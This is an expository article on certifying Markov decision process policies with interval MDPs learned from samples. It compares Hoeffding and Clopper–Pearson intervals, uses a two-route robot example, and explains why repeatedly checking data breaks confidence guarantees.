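# Certifying policies with interval Markov decision processes learned from samples

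## Background: judging a policy when the environment's probabilities are unknown

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves from state to state. At each step a person or program picks an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state for that action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Given a policy and all the probabilities, a computer can calculate how likely the system is to do what its designers want, such as reach a destination safely.

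The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the need for exact probabilities as often prohibitive, because in many applications one can only estimate them from data. Interval MDPs can still provide a guarantee from such data. One replaces each unknown probability with a range of values consistent with the data, then computes the policy's performance under the worst values in those ranges. With a confidence level chosen in advance, the policy performs at least that well in the real system.

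Most research on unknown MDPs is about learning a good policy. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, instead ask whether one can verify a given policy from samples alone. The interval method can be used for both learning and verification. In their paper, a "certificate" is a function that gives each state a rank, where the rank falls on average at every step until the system reaches its target. Such a function proves that the policy reaches the target with probability 1. In the interval method, a certificate is instead the statement that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy satisfies its property with at least a computed probability, where δ is the chance of error that the user accepts.

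### A robot with two routes

An MDP consists of a finite set of states (including a start state), a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available in it. A state and an action available in it form a state–action pair. Without further assumptions, each pair's distribution must be learned separately, because observations of one pair give no information about another.

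Suppose a robot has to reach its charging dock in a building with an open stairwell. It can drive down a corridor of 10 cells or cross a single bridge. It passes each corridor cell safely with probability 0.99 and crosses the bridge safely with probability 0.88. If it fails on either route, it ends up in the stairwell.

This gives an MDP with twelve states: the ten cells, the dock and the stairwell. The robot starts in the first cell, where it can "drive on" or "take the bridge". In the other nine cells it can only drive on. That makes 11 state–action pairs whose probabilities the designer does not know, each with two possible successors, a safe one and the stairwell. The dock and the stairwell end the run, so there is nothing to learn about them.

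A policy for this robot only has to specify what to do in the first cell. In general, a policy may also randomise or base its choices on everything that has happened so far. Any policy removes the choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a system that runs on chance alone.

The designer wants the robot to reach the dock and never enter the stairwell. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating such requirements. It adds operators such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and its formulas refer to labels on the states. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) includes these labels in its definition of the model. With the labels "dock" and "stairwell", the robot's property becomes "not stairwell until dock", a pattern that *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) calls a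 reach-avoid objective. The "until" requires the robot to reach the dock eventually, so a robot that stalled forever in the fourth cell would violate the property even though it avoided the stairwell. Because the run ends at the dock, avoiding the stairwell until then means never entering it.

Every run of the robot either satisfies the property or violates it, so each policy has a definite probability of satisfying it, called the policy's value. For the corridor, we can compute the value backwards from the dock. It is 0.99 in the tenth cell, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 in the ninth, and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 in the first. The bridge has value 0.88, so the corridor is better by a little over two percentage points.

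A designer who knew all eleven probabilities would need no further analysis. When the probabilities must be estimated, small errors can change which route looks better, because the corridor's value is the product of ten unknown probabilities and the bridge's value is a single one. If the designer estimated 0.98 for each corridor cell instead of 0.99, the corridor would appear to be worth 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817, and the bridge would look better.

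### Chance and ignorance

The robot's problem has two sources of uncertainty. Even a designer who knew the building perfectly would see the robot fail on about 96 of every 1,000 corridor trips because of chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. A designer who does not know whether the pass probability of the third cell is 0.99 or 0.95 also faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

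Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the difference with a choice among biased coins. Someone who knows every bias picks the coin most likely to land heads, though it may still land tails. Without knowing the biases, they cannot be sure which coin to pick. The robot's designer likewise does not know the probabilities for the two routes, and so cannot be sure which one to choose.

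Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the unknown probabilities and average over them too, which is reasonable if there are grounds for the assignment. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. They argue that if nothing more is known about which masses are likely, there is no logical justification for treating the mass as random. The interval method follows this reasoning, so it averages over chance, where the model supplies probabilities, and assumes the worst case where nothing supplies them. The result is pessimistic, and a designer with good prior knowledge of how such buildings behave, and a willingness to rely on it, could often justify a higher number.

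### Sample, infer, solve

Kueffner and colleagues find a common structure in most existing methods for unknown MDPs. They call the steps sample, infer and solve.

Sampling means taking actions in the real system or a simulator of it and counting, for each state–action pair, how often the action was tried and how often each successor state followed. If the robot has driven on from the fourth cell 200 times and got through 198 times, the observed frequency of getting through is 0.99.

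Inference turns each frequency into an interval that probably contains the true probability. The interval's half-width, the distance from the frequency to either end, shrinks as the count grows, by a formula that depends on the statistical method. The result is an interval MDP, which has the same states and actions as the original but a lower and an upper bound in place of each probability. Bahmani and colleagues also require that, at each state-action pair, the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, because otherwise no probability distribution would fit within them.

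The distributions that fit the intervals make up the uncertainty set. This set can be tighter than the intervals suggest, because probabilities must sum to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action has two successors with intervals [0.5, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first successor's probability must be at least 0.6, because the second's can be at most 0.4.

Solving an interval Markov decision process means finding a policy's probability of success under the worst admissible choice of transition probabilities. The literature imagines that an opponent, called nature, makes this choice by picking whatever hurts the policy most from the uncertainty set, the set of admissible probabilities. The resulting probability of success is the policy's robust value. A designer who doesn't yet have a policy looks for the one with the highest robust value.

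Solving the model a second time, with nature choosing the probabilities within the intervals that most favor the policy, gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are too far apart, the usual procedure is to collect more samples and solve again. Repeating this can invalidate the guarantee, and Kueffner and colleagues argue that it does in most published versions, which allow the full error probability again in every round.

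One way to judge a policy without a model is to run it a few thousand times and count the successes. This would work well for the robot and a single fixed policy, since every run ends within ten steps. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, describe simulation as very efficient for systems without choices and properties with a time limit. Simulation falls short in two situations. When runs can go on forever, as Akshay and colleagues stress, a finite batch of successful runs cannot rule out a run that never reaches the goal. And when there are many policies to compare, each needs its own test runs. If each of the ten cells offered two actions, there would be 1,024 policies that fix one action per cell, and the best test score among them would probably be partly due to luck. An interval model uses the same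 counts for all of these policies.

### What the confidence refers to

The guarantee for a policy reads as follows:

Pr(true value ≥ robust value) ≥ 1 − δ

The true value is a fixed number determined by the building and the policy. The robust value is random because it depends on the data, and a different week of sampling would have produced different counts. The probability on the left is therefore over the draw of the data.

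With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals all contain the true probabilities at once. The true environment is then among the models that nature may choose from. Nature chooses the worst of these, so a policy's robust value cannot exceed its true value. Only the first step involves statistics, and it does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee also covers policies chosen after the data were collected. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) state in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that a robust policy computed from the learned model achieves at least its robust value on the true system, with the same confidence with which the model contains that system.

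Suppose a designer announces with confidence 0.95 that the corridor policy succeeds with probability at least 0.85. The 0.85 means that, on average, at least 85 in 100 of the robot's trips should end at the dock. The 0.95 refers to the collection of data. If a thousand teams each gathered their own samples in the same building and applied the same method, we would expect at most 50 of them to announce a lower bound that is too high.

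A team among those 50 cannot tell from its own data that it is one of them. The error in its floor also does not average out over time. If the true value is 0.80 and the announced floor is 0.85, the floor is wrong on the first day of operation and still wrong after a million trips. The certificate does not mean that 95% of trips succeed, or that the robot is safe on 95% of days.

The 0.95 is also not strictly the probability that a particular lower bound, once computed, is correct. The true value either exceeds that bound or does not, and assigning a probability to this would require prior knowledge that the method does not use. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) discuss a die of unknown bias that is thrown five times without showing a certain face. A standard inequality with δ = 0.1 then places the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55. They add that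 even a fair die could in principle show the same face a million times in a row. Samples can therefore be misleading, and δ limits how often they lead the method to a wrong result.

The literature calls such guarantees PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Strictly, a PAC result lies within some chosen ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. A certificate is weaker because it only bounds the value from below. A lower bound of 0.3 for the corridor would be valid but useless. A certificate also does not imply that the policy is the best available, and it applies only to the environment that produced the samples.

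### Where the samples come from, and what is known beforehand

What one can certify depends heavily on how one may collect data. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the least restrictive, one can sample any state–action pair on demand, for example by placing the robot in the seventh cell as often as one likes. More commonly, one can only start runs from the initial state and choose actions along the way. The robot still reaches the tenth cell on about 91% of its corridor runs, but in a larger system some states may come up very rarely. In the most restrictive arrangement, one receives a fixed data set. If it contains only corridor trips, the probability of crossing the bridge could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best floor one can certify for the bridge is 0.

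It also matters whether the learner can reset the system and start again. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that with resets a learner can find arbitrarily good policies after a number of trials that does not grow with the number of states. Without resets this is impossible in general, because an early mistake may permanently cut off part of the system.

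Sampling also carries a risk that the formulas do not account for. Kueffner and colleagues state that their setting involves exploring unsafe states. If the pass probability is 0.99, a thousand attempts should produce about ten falls down the stairs. For a physical robot, this is a strong reason to sample in a simulator, but the certificate then applies to the simulator rather than the robot.

The other question is what the designer knows in advance. In a white box the designer knows all the probabilities and needs no samples. In a grey box the designer knows which successors of each state–action pair have non-zero probability, called the support, but not the probabilities themselves. The two-route robot is a grey box, because the designer knows that each action leads either onward or into the stairwell. In a black box the designer doesn't know the support either, so some cell might have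 a third outcome that has not yet occurred.

Ashok and colleagues use slightly different definitions. Their grey box gives only the number of successors of each state-action pair, which is enough to identify all the successors once that many different ones have been observed. Their black box assumes a known lower bound p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities, because finitely many samples cannot rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability.

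### Origins

Models that use ranges instead of exact probabilities existed before they were used with data. Suilen and colleagues trace them to interval Markov chains in formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving systems correct, and to bounded-parameter MDPs in artificial intelligence. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, proposed the latter both for uncertain parameters and for lumping similar states together. Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, a 1997 paper with a later online date, focused on lumping. There an interval records how much the probabilities vary within a group of states, and no sampling takes place. The paper already uses worst-case reasoning, since the value of its "pessimistic model" is a lower bound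 for every model in the family. The journal article *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), by the same three authors, describes an algorithm that computes the tightest sound bounds for a given policy.

The statistical intervals came from reinforcement learning, where learners used them to guide exploration. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, analysed a learner that explores by optimism. In the simplest case, a row of slot machines, such a learner plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. Their success criterion limits the number of steps on which the learner acts badly, but doesn't require it to recognise when its policy has become good. Certifying a policy does require this, and uses the lower end of the interval instead.

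Ashok and colleagues combined learned intervals with model checking, the automatic verification of temporal properties, for goals without a time limit. Another group's earlier algorithm had PAC guarantees for such goals in theory, but even on some systems with 12 states it had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. Ashok and colleagues learned a model with an interval for each transition probability and often got reasonably precise answers within minutes.

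## From transition counts to probability intervals

For a state–action pair (s,a) and a successor s′, let N = #(s,a) be the number of times the system took action a in state s, and let k = #(s,a,s′) be the number of those times it moved to s′. The observed frequency p̂ = k/N estimates the true probability p. Each time the system takes action a in state s, it moves to s′ with probability p, so estimating p is like estimating a coin's bias from k heads in N tosses.

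An interval method computes a lower and an upper bound on p from N, k and an error probability δ_T, which is this transition's share of the error budget. The method is sound if, for every possible value of p, the interval contains p with probability at least 1 − δ_T. If N = 0, the interval is [0, 1].

### Hoeffding's interval

The usual choice in verification rests on a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, note that it often goes by Hoeffding's name, because he proved a more general inequality. Whatever p is, the frequency exceeds it by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). The same holds for falling short, so the chance of an error of ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ_T and solving for ε gives the half-width:

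ε = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N))

The interval runs from p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Halving ε takes four times as many samples. A stricter δ_T widens the interval only modestly, because ε depends on δ_T through a logarithm. At N = 1,000, reducing δ_T from 0.05 to 0.005 increases ε from 0.043 to 0.055.

The half-width doesn't depend on k, so it has to be large enough for a fair coin. The typical error of a frequency is √(p(1−p)/N). At N = 1,000 that is about 0.016 for a fair coin but only 0.003 for a corridor cell that the robot passes 99% of the time, so the interval for the cell is far wider than necessary.

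### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method computes the interval directly from the binomial distribution. The lower bound is the value of p at which k or more heads in N tosses would have probability δ_T/2. Any smaller p would make that even less likely, so the method excludes it. The upper bound is the value at which k or fewer heads would have probability δ_T/2. If k = 0 the lower bound is 0, and if k = N the upper bound is 1. Software computes the lower bound as the δ_T/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1) and the upper bound as the 1 − δ_T/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k).

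The method is sound because the interval misses the true p with probability at most δ_T. The lower bound exceeds p only if the count lands in an upper tail that has probability less than δ_T/2 under p. Likewise, the upper bound falls below p only if the count lands in a lower tail that has probability less than δ_T/2 under p.

The gain is easiest to see for a cell that the robot has passed N times out of N. The lower bound p on the chance of passing then solves p^N = δ_T/2, which puts the chance of falling at no more than about ln(2/δ_T)/N. Hoeffding's interval allows a chance of up to √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N)), which shrinks like 1/√N instead of 1/N. With N = 1,000 and δ_T = 0.05/11, the share that each of the robot's 11 intervals will get below, the two bounds are 0.006 and 0.055. Hoeffding's interval therefore still includes a 5% chance of falling, although a thousand visits without a fall would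 then have a probability of about 5 in 10²³.

Kueffner and colleagues set the Clopper–Pearson interval to [0, 1] whenever k = 0 or k = N. This is sound, but a cell with a thousand passes and no falls would then have a worse bound than a cell with one fall.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also proved that an interval method another group had devised for continuous systems is Clopper–Pearson with δ_T divided by N, which makes its intervals wider than necessary. For the cell with a thousand passes, the division reduces the lower bound on p from 0.994 to 0.987, which more than doubles the chance of falling that the designer has to allow for.

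### Intervals that miss too often

The interval in most introductory textbooks, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/N), where z comes from the normal distribution. Budde and colleagues class it as unsound, along with several refinements of it, because such methods reach the promised confidence only on average over all values of p. Suppose p = 0.99 and the designer takes 50 samples and asks for 90% confidence. The sample contains no failures with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. In that case p̂ = 1 and the formula gives the interval [1, 1], which does not contain p. So the "90%" interval contains p less than 40% of the time. Probabilities near 1 are to be expected in a system that someone hopes to certify as safe.

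Experts disagree about whether the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, a popular method, is sound. Meggendorfer and colleagues list it as sound and recommend it when p̂ is near ½. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes Meggendorfer and both coauthors, later classify it as unsound. They report that its coverage falls below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1. Certificates need intervals that hold under both conditions, since dividing the error budget makes the confidence required of each interval very high. I think Clopper–Pearson is the safer default.

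### Splitting the error budget

A certificate needs all the intervals to be right at once. Let m be the number of intervals, and build each one with δ_T = δ/m. The containment proof then takes a few lines:

1. Each interval misses its true probability with probability at most δ/m.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So the probability that any interval misses is at most m × δ/m = δ.
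3. Otherwise every true probability lies inside its interval. The true probabilities at each pair also sum to 1, so together they form one of the models that the interval MDP allows.

The true MDP therefore lies in the interval MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound holds even when the events are dependent. This is essential here because a visit to a state-action pair that leads to one successor cannot lead to another, so the counts for the two successors are dependent.

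The value of m depends on what the designer knows. Schnitzer and colleagues divide δ by |S × A × S|, which gives a share to every combination of state, action and next state. For the robot that is 12 × 2 × 12 = 288 shares, and the Hoeffding half-width at δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000 is 0.068. Only 22 of these combinations can occur, and a designer who knows which ones can divide δ by 22 instead, which gives a half-width of 0.058. When a state-action pair has two successors, one interval is enough, because if p lies in [l, u] then 1 − p lies in [1 − u, 1 − l]. That leaves 11 intervals and a half-width of 0.055. Cutting the number of shares from 288 to 11 narrows the interval by only about a fifth, again because m appears inside a logarithm.

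### Samples that come from runs

The binomial formulas assume N independent draws from one distribution. Kueffner and colleagues point out that the Markov property still allows each state-action pair to be treated separately when samples are collected along runs, even though the robot reaches the tenth cell only if it has passed the nine before it.

To see why, suppose that before the first run we draw an endless list of successors for each state-action pair, with every entry drawn independently from that pair's true distribution. When the system takes action a in state s for the i-th time, it moves to the i-th entry on the list for (s,a). Runs produced this way have the same probabilities as real ones, because in an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy and events elsewhere affect when the system reaches an entry, but not what the entry is. The first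 N entries are therefore N independent draws, even if the designer changes the policy between runs in response to the data.

The binomial formulas may not apply if the number of visits, N, depends on the outcomes being counted. In a fixed number of corridor runs they still apply, because the visits to the tenth cell depend only on the lists for earlier cells, but N may depend on the counted outcomes where an action can lead back to its own state. A safe remedy is to fix N beforehand, use only the first N visits to each pair, and assign [0, 1] to any pair with fewer visits. A designer who looks at the intervals before deciding whether to sample more breaks this rule and needs a different kind of interval.

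### The robot at 1,000 samples per pair

Suppose the designer samples each of the robot's 11 pairs 1,000 times, with δ = 0.05, and the counts equal their expected values, 990 passes in every corridor cell and 880 on the bridge. Each interval gets δ_T = 0.05/11 ≈ 0.0045. Then ln(2/δ_T) = ln 440 ≈ 6.09, and the Hoeffding half-width is √(6.09/2,000) ≈ 0.055.

The table adds the empirical Bernstein interval, which Kueffner and colleagues also define. This interval uses the sample variance plus a correction that shrinks like 1/N. The last column gives the product of the ten lower bounds for the corridor, which is the worst case for that route.

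| Method | Corridor cell | Bridge | Corridor, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | [0.935, 1] | [0.825, 0.935] | 0.51 |
| Empirical Bernstein | [0.963, 1] | [0.828, 0.932] | 0.69 |
| Clopper–Pearson | [0.977, 0.997] | [0.848, 0.907] | 0.80 |

The choice of formula hardly affects the certified lower bound for the bridge. For the corridor, whose true value is 0.904, it moves the bound from 0.51 to 0.80 on the same samples, because small losses at each of ten steps multiply. All three methods still certify a higher value for the bridge, although the corridor is the better route, so a designer who picks the route with the best guarantee would pick the wrong one at this sample size.

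### A ball around the whole distribution

Instead of bounding successors one at a time, one can bound the error of the whole distribution. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a pair with d successors and error share δ_P, a bound due to Weissman and others puts the true distribution within the following L1 distance of the observed frequencies, with probability at least 1 − δ_P:

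√(2 ln((2^d − 2)/δ_P) / N)

The distributions within that distance form a ball. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, reinforcement-learning algorithms such as UCRL2 use this construction.

With two successors, the L1 ball gives the same interval as Hoeffding's inequality. The errors in the two probabilities are equal and opposite, so the L1 distance is twice the size of either error, and half the ball's radius is exactly Hoeffding's half-width. For the robot, the Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore narrower than the ball's as well as Hoeffding's.

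With more successors, the comparison depends on the form of the worst case. Inside the ball, a single probability can be off by at most half the radius, √(ln((2^d − 2)/δ_P)/(2N)). Hoeffding intervals that split δ_P over d successors have half-width √(ln(2d/δ_P)/(2N)). The two are equal at d = 3, and the Hoeffding intervals are narrower for d ≥ 4. But the intervals let many probabilities shift at once, whereas the ball limits the total shift.

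Suppose a state–action pair has ten successors, each observed in 100 of 1,000 samples, and δ_P = 0.05/11. If one successor is dangerous, nature can raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.178 within the ball, 0.165 within Hoeffding intervals and 0.137 within Clopper–Pearson intervals. If five are dangerous, nature can raise their combined probability from 0.5 to 0.578 within the ball, about 0.65 within Clopper–Pearson intervals and about 0.82 within Hoeffding intervals. So the ball is tighter when many successors of moderate probability are dangerous, and intervals are tighter when only one successor is dangerous or the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

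Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer intervals to the ball. They cite earlier work showing that the ball does poorly when a state-action pair has many successors, and that proving a property takes the fewest samples when the model is rewritten so that every pair has only two. In the rewritten model, the ball coincides with Hoeffding's interval, and better binomial intervals are available.

### Fewer intervals to learn

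*What Are the Odds?*, by the same three authors, also identifies probabilities that don't need to be estimated. A state-action pair with one successor needs no interval, and a pair with two needs only one because the probabilities sum to 1. This doesn't extend to three successors, because the error in a third probability calculated from the other two can be the sum of their errors.

They also multiply the confidence levels of the pairs instead of using the union bound. If the errors at different pairs are independent, each of the robot's 11 pairs may fail with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/11) ≈ 0.00465 instead of 0.00455. This gain is tiny, and it requires independence, which the union bound does not.

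Larger savings come from analyzing the graph, which identifies the states from which the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0 or 1, whatever the exact transition probabilities are. An end component is a set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever and move it from any state to any other with probability 1. The probabilities inside it therefore don't affect the best achievable chance of reaching the goal. They can affect a fixed policy's chance, because that policy may leave the component by an exit from which it is less likely to reach the goal, so a designer certifying a fixed policy cannot skip them for this reason.

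Finally, one can merge a state that has a single predecessor into the step before it and learn one combined probability instead of two. Repeating this turns the robot's corridor into a single action with two outcomes, dock or stairwell. Only two probabilities remain, one per route, and each gets δ/2. If 904 of 1,000 corridor runs succeed, the Clopper–Pearson floor for the corridor is 0.881, compared with 0.80 for the ten separate cells. The floor for the bridge is 0.855, so the corridor now has the better guarantee for about the same amount of driving.

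Merging works this well because the corridor offers no choices. If every cell had two actions, each of the 1,024 policies would become a merged action with its own probability to learn. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore merge only where doing so reduces the number of probabilities to learn. They also warn that in a region with loops, a single merged sample can take exponentially many steps.

To measure the savings, they took eight models from a standard benchmark collection and a Mars rover model, in 26 variants altogether. Their baseline was Hoeffding's interval with δ split evenly over all transitions. They first calculated how many samples each method needs in the worst case to learn every probability to a given precision, with δ = 0.1:

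| Change to the baseline | Average saving factor | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One interval for two successors | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Multiplication across pairs | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merged end components | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Merged chains | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All combined | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| All combined, skipping whatever the property does not need | 90.59 | 1,578.88 |

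The worst case for Clopper–Pearson is a frequency of ½, so the factor of 1.28 found there understates the gain in systems like the corridor. The average factor of about 91 overstates the typical gain, because one variant of a Pac-Man model accounts for most of it. The median over the 26 variants is about 5.

A second experiment used actual data. For nine problems, they collected runs under random actions, computed the baseline's interval for the property, and checked how few of those runs their own method needed to match its width. The savings ranged from a factor of 2 to 134, with a median of 14. In the best case, a model of a network protocol, their method needed 455 runs to match the width the baseline reached with 61,140. The abstract of the published version gives the savings as "up to two orders of magnitude", which describes the top of this range. A large factor doesn't guarantee a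 useful answer. On a wireless-network model, the baseline used 2.5 million runs to produce a nearly useless interval of width 0.91, and their method needed 179,000 runs to match it.

The combined figures in the table use the disputed Wilson interval. On its own, this interval saved a factor of 1.29 on average, compared with 1.28 for Clopper–Pearson, so switching to Clopper–Pearson should reduce the savings only slightly.

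## Keeping the guarantee valid while data keeps arriving

The Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson formulas require a sample size fixed in advance, and sampling until the result is good enough violates that requirement. With 1,000 samples of each state–action pair, the robot's designer can certify the corridor at 0.80. Suppose the building's owner insists on 0.85, so the designer collects another 1,000 samples per pair, computes new intervals at δ = 0.05, solves again, and repeats until the lower bound reaches 0.85. The sample size then depends on the data. The same is true of most published methods for unknown MDPs, which use this loop but usually stop once the upper and lower bounds on the value are within a chosen ε of each other.

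### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

A fixed-time interval misses p with probability at most δ at any one sample count. If the designer computes one interval after 100 samples and another after 200, the chance that at least one misses p can exceed δ. For normally distributed averages and a 5% miss rate at each look, that chance is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

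An interval that misses the true probability does harm only if the designer stops sampling while it is wrong, but the stopping rule makes that more likely. Someone who samples until the certified lower bound reaches 0.85 will stop early if favorable outcomes happen to be overrepresented in the samples. According to Kueffner and colleagues, the faulty proofs assume that the chance of error given that sampling has stopped equals the overall chance of error.

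The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the gap between an observed frequency and p returns, infinitely often, to almost √(2p(1−p) ln ln N / N). A fixed-time half-width shrinks like a constant divided by √N. Since ln ln N eventually exceeds any constant, the frequency must at some point be further from p than the interval reaches. Kueffner and colleagues turn this into a lemma about every fixed-time interval that contains the observed frequency and whose greatest width shrinks at the usual rate. If δ is small enough, there is a p that the interval will, with probability 1, miss at some sample count. The lemma covers Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

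They also construct a loop that stops only when its interval excludes the true value. Suppose the robot passes a gate with probability p and then takes a second step that always succeeds, so its value is p. The designer has sampled the second step so little that its interval is still [0, 1]. The interval for the whole trip is then [0, U], where U is the upper bound for the gate. If the designer wants a width below ε, and ε happens to equal p, the loop stops the first time U falls below p. This happens with probability 1, and the interval then excludes p. (The printed example swaps the two steps, but the argument needs them in this order.) The case is contrived, because the designer must neglect one step and pick an ε that matches an unknown number.

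When data are checked repeatedly, Hoeffding's interval may take a very long time to fail. For a fair coin and δ = 0.05, the fluctuations described by the law of the iterated logarithm exceed the half-width only when ln ln N > ln 40, at about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. The interval can miss the coin's bias sooner by chance, but it does so only about 0.7% of the time at a single look, so the chance of a miss across seven looks is still below 5%. For a single coin, Hoeffding's width also depends only on N, so a rule that stops at a given width fixes N in advance. In an MDP, the width of the value bounds depends on the observed frequencies, so the stopping time under such a rule can depend on the data.

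The Clopper–Pearson interval is less conservative. Budde and colleagues calculated that if one recomputes it after every sample and stops when its half-width reaches 0.05, the actual coverage at a stated confidence of 90% falls below 90% for some values of p.

### The charge against earlier proofs

In their paper of June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues claim that most earlier work on unknown MDPs spends the whole error budget again in every round, and that this invalidates its proofs of correctness. They name six works:

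- Weininger, Grover and colleagues (2021), *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*
- Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*
- Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*
- Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes under Limited Sampling Access*
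- Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*

The critics are partly correcting themselves, since Weininger is an author of the 2021 paper and Wienhöft of the one by Baier and colleagues.

Kueffner and colleagues argue that the proofs use only the fact that each interval is valid at a fixed sample count. Earlier work by the statistician Jesse Frey had already shown that a loop built on Clopper–Pearson intervals, which have this property, can miss too often. Tossing a coin is a very small MDP, so validity at a fixed sample count does not imply the proofs' conclusion. If the proofs have the form that Kueffner and colleagues describe, this leaves the loop's certificates unproven, but it does not show that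 any published number is wrong. They concede that they could not find an implementation with Hoeffding's bound that fails reliably. If the loop could run for at most ten rounds, with sample sizes planned in advance, the union bound would still limit the error probability to 10δ.

The same mistake is common in tools that check Markov chains by simulation. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 10 tools for estimating a probability to a requested precision, and only 2 used a sound one.

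The exception among MDP methods is the 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, which allows an error probability of only δ/2^i in round i. Kueffner and colleagues know of no other sound MDP method. They found that the algorithm's original code did not distribute the confidence properly and rewrote it for their comparison. The bug does not affect the proof.

### Spreading the error budget over time

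The simplest solution is to fix the sample size before collecting data. According to Budde and colleagues, estimating one probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson in its worst case, a frequency of ½. A designer who suspects that the probability is near 0 or 1 can use part of the error probability δ for a rough first estimate, then calculate a smaller final sample size from it. Frey instead computes a stricter confidence level that keeps the guarantee valid when the data are checked repeatedly, but the computation becomes very hard at sample sizes between 100 and 1,000.

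The designer can fix in advance an infinite grid of sample counts n₁ < n₂ < … and compute an interval at each one. The i-th interval gets an error probability of δ/h(i), where the numbers 1/h(i) sum to at most 1. By the union bound, the probability that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most δ. Between grid points, the designer uses the intersection of all intervals computed so far.

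The choice of h matters a great deal. With exponential spending, look i gets δ/2^i. With squared spending, it gets 6δ/(π²i²). Both sets of shares sum to δ, but the exponential ones run out much faster. On an evenly spaced grid with b samples between looks, Hoeffding's half-width under exponential spending is

√((ln(2/δ) + i ln 2) / (2bi))

The number of looks i appears both above and below the line, so the half-width tends to √(ln 2/(2b)) instead of 0. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens with every standard interval. The table shows the half-widths for one of the robot's 11 intervals, with δ = 0.05 overall and a look every 100 samples:

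| Samples | One look, fixed in advance | Squared spending | Exponential spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| 100,000 | 0.0055 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.059 |

The experiments in the 2019 paper used exponential spending and 10,000 simulated runs per round, which is an evenly spaced grid. If each run visits a pair once, the half-width for that pair cannot fall below 0.006, which is harmless. If only one run in a thousand reaches the pair, the lower limit is 0.19. The paper's guarantee holds for any schedule, but convergence requires a suitable one.

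Grids with growing gaps give narrower intervals in the long run. If the gaps double each time, exponential spending does converge, at the rate √(log N / N), and squared spending converges at √(log log N / N). With looks at 200, 400, 800 samples and so on, squared spending gives the robot's interval a half-width of 0.0074 at 102,400 samples, compared with 0.0100 for looks every 100 samples. However, the designer must then wait until 204,800 samples for the next improvement.

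### Intervals that hold at every moment

A union bound over a grid is wasteful. It adds up the error of every look as if a miss at 1,000 samples had nothing to do with a miss at 1,001, although the two intervals share almost all their data. A confidence sequence exploits the overlap. A fixed-time interval I_N satisfies

for every N: Pr(p ∈ I_N) ≥ 1 − δ

and a confidence sequence satisfies

Pr(for every N: p ∈ I_N) ≥ 1 − δ

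The only difference is that "for every N" is now inside the probability. This property is usually called time-uniformity or anytime validity (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026).

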